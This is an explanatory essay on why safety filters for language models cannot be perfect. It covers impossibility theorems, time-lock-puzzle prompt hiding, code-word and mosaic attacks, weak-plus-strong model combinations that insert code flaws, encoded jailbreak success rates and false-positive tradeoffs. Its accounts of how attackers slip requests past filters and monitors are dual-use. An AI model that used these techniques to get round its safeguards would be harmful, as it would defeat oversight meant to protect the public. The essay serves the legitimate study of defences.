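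Part of the argument is that no filter can always tell whether a program is malware. For any program A, one can write a program B that runs A in isolation and then, if A finishes, deletes the user's files. B is harmful only if A finishes, so a filter that always recognised malware would also reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends his result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

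These proofs assume computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, though they point out that detecting malware is also difficult in practice.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce every finite string of text. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, and show that an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not. Under an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

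Real chatbots have a maximum answer length, so the number of possible answers is finite. An exact filter therefore exists in principle, if only as a gigantic table that lists the right verdict for every answer. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce such a filter for every length limit. But this doesn't prove that an exact filter for one particular chatbot would be impossible, or even expensive, to build.

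A filter can also make infinitely many mistakes but make them very rarely. Suppose a finite set of common texts makes up 99.9% of what a model produces. A filter that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else would never pass a forbidden text, and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs. Someone would still have to sort the common texts correctly, which may be the hard part. Amer and colleagues use a similar construction to show that their theorem sets no minimum error rate.

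Another proof by Glukhov and colleagues, about codes, does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a code in which "The cat is asleep" stands for one line of a weapon recipe. Sending that user the sentence is as harmful as sending the line itself. Any harmless sentence could stand for any harmful one, and a filter that reads only the answer can't detect which codes the user knows. It would therefore have to block everything to guarantee that no disguised recipe gets through.

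This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter doesn't receive the request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover filters that check the request and answer together. Anthropic's exchange classifier is such a filter, and it would normally receive the agreement about the cat as part of the request.

An attacker who wants a recipe doesn't know its wording in advance, so can't prepare a harmless sentence to stand for each line. The attacker needs a general cipher instead, and most ciphers produce text that looks encoded. An operator can have the filter block any text it can't read, which would affect few honest users.

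A filter can also use the model's internal activity. In the published version of their paper, *Position* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues leave such methods out because they offer no clear guarantee. Internal activity is at best a proxy for the meaning of a text, and an attacker may find cases where the proxy is wrong. That is a fair reason to say the method can't be guaranteed to work, but a filter without a guarantee can still be accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested a filter of this kind, called a probe, that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 (every stage of its computation). About 1.4% of recorded jailbreaks succeeded against it, but nobody had designed those jailbreaks to fool a probe. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

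### A filter that costs less than its model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) explain why a filter should need less computation than the model it filters. If the filter were just as powerful, the developer could use it in the model's place, and would then have to make the filter safe. A very large filter would also be slow and expensive. Their main theorem shows how an attacker could exploit the difference in computing power.

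The theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. Somebody can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of work. In the original version, the solver has to find

r^(2^t) mod n

Solving the puzzle means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and doing the same to each result until there have been t squarings. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they chose n as the product of two secret primes, p and q. They can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is far smaller.

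For example, let p = 7, q = 11, n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, finds a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t.

Ball and colleagues use a puzzle of this kind to hide a request:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
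2. With some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers. The attacker uses them in place of the random numbers with which a language model picks its words, and so generates an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.
4. The guarded model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

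Let G be any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts. The theorem states that there exist a model M′ and an attacker's prompt generator G′, about as fast as G, such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful outputs and no input filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell them from prompts from G. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. Quantum computers could break the puzzles that use prime numbers, but other versions may resist them.

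The theorem doesn't show that any existing chatbot has this weakness. Ball and colleagues designed M′ to look for hidden puzzles, which developers have no reason to make an ordinary chatbot do. They reply that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one counterexample refutes the general claim. They also cite a flaw in contracts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum that seemed purely theoretical until somebody used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The reply is strongest for a regulator who can't inspect the model. A developer only needs a filter that works for its own model, and knows much more than a regulator does about how it trained that model.

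The theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals. A probe has that access, and may detect traces of a hidden request once the model has decoded it. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues on recorded attacks, a probe that passed doubtful cases to a small classifier did better than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and that government auditors should have it.

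The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds a small experiment. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past Google's ShieldGemma. When the researchers encoded the prompts in various ways, 66% to 88% got past Llama Guard 2 and 78% to 92% got past ShieldGemma. This supports the claim that an attacker can exploit a small filter's limited ability to decode text. But the attacker had to ask the model openly to decode something, a sign that a better filter could treat as suspicious and that the prompt in the theorem doesn't contain.

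The same group proved a theorem about output filters that applies when harm is difficult to recognise, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They write that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to recognise. A chemist can recognise instructions for a nerve agent, so the theorem is weak evidence that a filter must miss them in plain text. The attacker would have to disguise them, and the filter could then look for the disguise.

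Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the result to any filter-based system and any future technology. That goes beyond the theorem about input filters, which covers only filters that are much weaker than the model and have no access to its internals.

### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Suppose that a filter reads every code and judges every text correctly. An attacker could still split a forbidden task across separate conversations, as in the attacks that Li and colleagues described. Glukhov and colleagues call these mosaic prompts, and write the forbidden text as

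w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

The pieces e₁ to eₙ are all permissible, and S is the structure that joins them.

In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two answers, "yes" and "no". The attacker has the model convert a forbidden answer into ones and zeros, then asks for the digits one at a time. At eight digits per character, a 2,000-character answer would take 16,000 questions. An input filter could block those questions, and a monitor would have 16,000 chances to detect the pattern.

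The attacker also has to know the structure S. Any text can be assembled from letters, but a model that supplies the letters doesn't help an attacker who must already know their order. The danger therefore varies from task to task, depending on how much of the difficulty is in getting the pieces and how much is in joining them.

A second model can supply what the attacker lacks. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with 100 programming tasks and three security flaws for each. They asked a strong model, Claude 3 Opus, for ordinary secure code, then had a weaker open model add the flaw. An attempt counted as a success if the final code performed the task correctly and contained the flaw.

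| Weaker model | Success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it almost always refused when the request mentioned the flaw. In the combined attack, it received only a harmless request and answered it correctly. A filter on Opus could have prevented the attack only by blocking requests for secure code. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the code instead of security experts, and the models are now old, but the jump from 2% to 43% is too large for a few grading errors to explain.

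*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) concludes from such problems that resistance to jailbreaks gives "a false sense of safety". It recommends measuring how much a model's answers help an attacker infer dangerous information, even when each answer is acceptable on its own. It warns that a proper defence based on this measure would inevitably make the model less useful to honest users.

The usual reply is to monitor whole conversations and accounts. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend methods from computer security, such as controlling access and monitoring users. Anthropic's monitoring caught the espionage campaign whose operators had split up their work, but one detected campaign doesn't show how often monitoring succeeds. Monitoring also can't cover a second model running on the attacker's own computer, where the harmful step took place in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

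An operator can control an agent's actions instead of its text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. For example, a company could prevent its agent from sending files outside the network, even if someone worded the instructions innocently or split them into harmless-looking parts. This doesn't help when the harm comes from a person reading the answer.

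### Repeated attempts

Filters have to withstand people who choose their inputs after seeing what failed. Amer and colleagues express the difference from ordinary accuracy in a simple bound. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time, then

average loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, 1% of those attacks succeed, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The average loss is then at least 10 cents per use, or $1 million over 10 million uses. The filter's accuracy on everyone else's messages does not change this figure.

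Zou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that defences for language models might fare no better than those for image classifiers. Attacks on image classifiers were still "an omnipresent phenomenon", they wrote, after a decade of research. Developers almost never used the best defences, which took too much computation, made classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and usually stopped only a narrow kind of attack. Zou and colleagues also suggested that researchers consider alternatives to repairing a model after it has learned to produce harmful content.

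The comparison is weaker for today's text filters. An attacker can alter a picture in ways that nobody can see, but Zou and colleagues note that replacing a word is nearly always visible, so a text filter has something to detect. Anthropic's 2026 filters also add little computation and refuse few requests, which addresses much of the complaint about computation and accuracy. The complaint about narrowness is harder to answer, because testers keep finding methods that a filter's designers had not anticipated, including the reconstruction attacks that got past Anthropic's 2025 classifiers.

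Better refusal training can't be relied on to close every gap a filter leaves. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2024) argues that if training makes a behaviour less likely without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. This result is only about the model, and an attacker still has to find the prompt and get it past any filter.

A provider can make the search harder. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success and the provider closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker about a 2% chance, so success takes about 50 accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if every account needs a verified identity, but a minor one if an email address is enough.

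### The cost of a stricter filter

An operator can catch more attacks by lowering the filter's threshold, but the rarity of harmful requests makes this expensive.

Suppose that a service handles 10 million harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones. Its filter has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and catches 95% of the harmful exchanges. It wrongly blocks 10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 exchanges and correctly blocks 95. The share of blocks that are correct is

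95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%

The rate of 0.05% is realistic, since Anthropic's final system refused about that share of traffic. The company's figure includes correct refusals as well as mistakes, but with so little harmful traffic the difference is probably small. The table compares the example with a looser and a stricter threshold, using invented rates:

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
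|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80 of 100 | 0.005% | 500 | 13.8% |
| As above | 95 of 100 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Stricter | 99 of 100 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The stricter threshold stops four more harmful exchanges but blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 11,250 for each additional harmful one it stops. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the four exchanges concern nerve agents, but it is hard to justify if they concern rude poems. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin in biology. Amer and colleagues add that blocking harmless exchanges can also be dangerous, for instance if it withholds a warning or a remedy, so an operator can't assume that the stricter setting is safer.

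Because so few blocks are correct, a single block is also poor evidence against a user, though it is useful for deciding where to look. In the original example, about one in 54 blocked exchanges is harmful, compared with about one in 100,000 of all exchanges. A slower classifier or a human reviewer can examine the 5,095 blocked exchanges much more easily than all 10 million, and can overturn mistaken blocks. This reduces the burden on honest users, but doesn't catch the five harmful exchanges that the filter missed.

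The filter also may not keep catching 95% of harmful requests, because that rate applies to one mixture of attacks. If an attacker finds a disguise that always works and uses it for all 100 harmful requests, the filter will catch none of them and still block 5,000 harmless exchanges.

### Impossible to bypass, or only costly

The people who build filters mostly accept that some harmful content will get through. Cunningham and colleagues begin their paper by conceding that "no defenses are perfectly robust". Glukhov and colleagues accept that classifiers can make attacks harder. The two groups disagree over whether to judge a safeguard by how hard it is to bypass or by whether anyone can bypass it at all.

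Glukhov and colleagues want the kind of guarantees that computer security sometimes provides, and they call it "fundamentally misguided" to rely on language models to recognise forbidden meaning. Their standard makes most sense when a single successful attack would be disastrous. If one group could use one set of answers to kill thousands of people, it matters little that the filter stopped everyone else. A bypass can also become much cheaper once someone has found it, as the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers suggests.

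Cunningham and colleagues instead measure how many hours and queries testers need to find a serious weakness. Testers found only one in the final system, and it took them 30 hours. A developer can use such figures to compare two imperfect filters, which isn't possible with a standard that both fail. For most kinds of misuse, this approach is more useful. Thirty hours of skilled work would deter someone who wants to send a few fraudulent emails and could write them without help.

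But the effort needed to break a filter means little unless the developer specifies who is attacking it. Thirty hours is trivial for a government, and an expert with automated tools may need much less time than a typical bounty hunter. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state the error rate it tolerates, the expected use and the kind of attacker, and keep proved guarantees separate from measured results. A developer could then promise, for example, that its filter would withstand a novice for a month without also promising that it would withstand a well-funded laboratory. Testers could check the promise about novices, but would have to repeat the test whenever a new attack method appeared.
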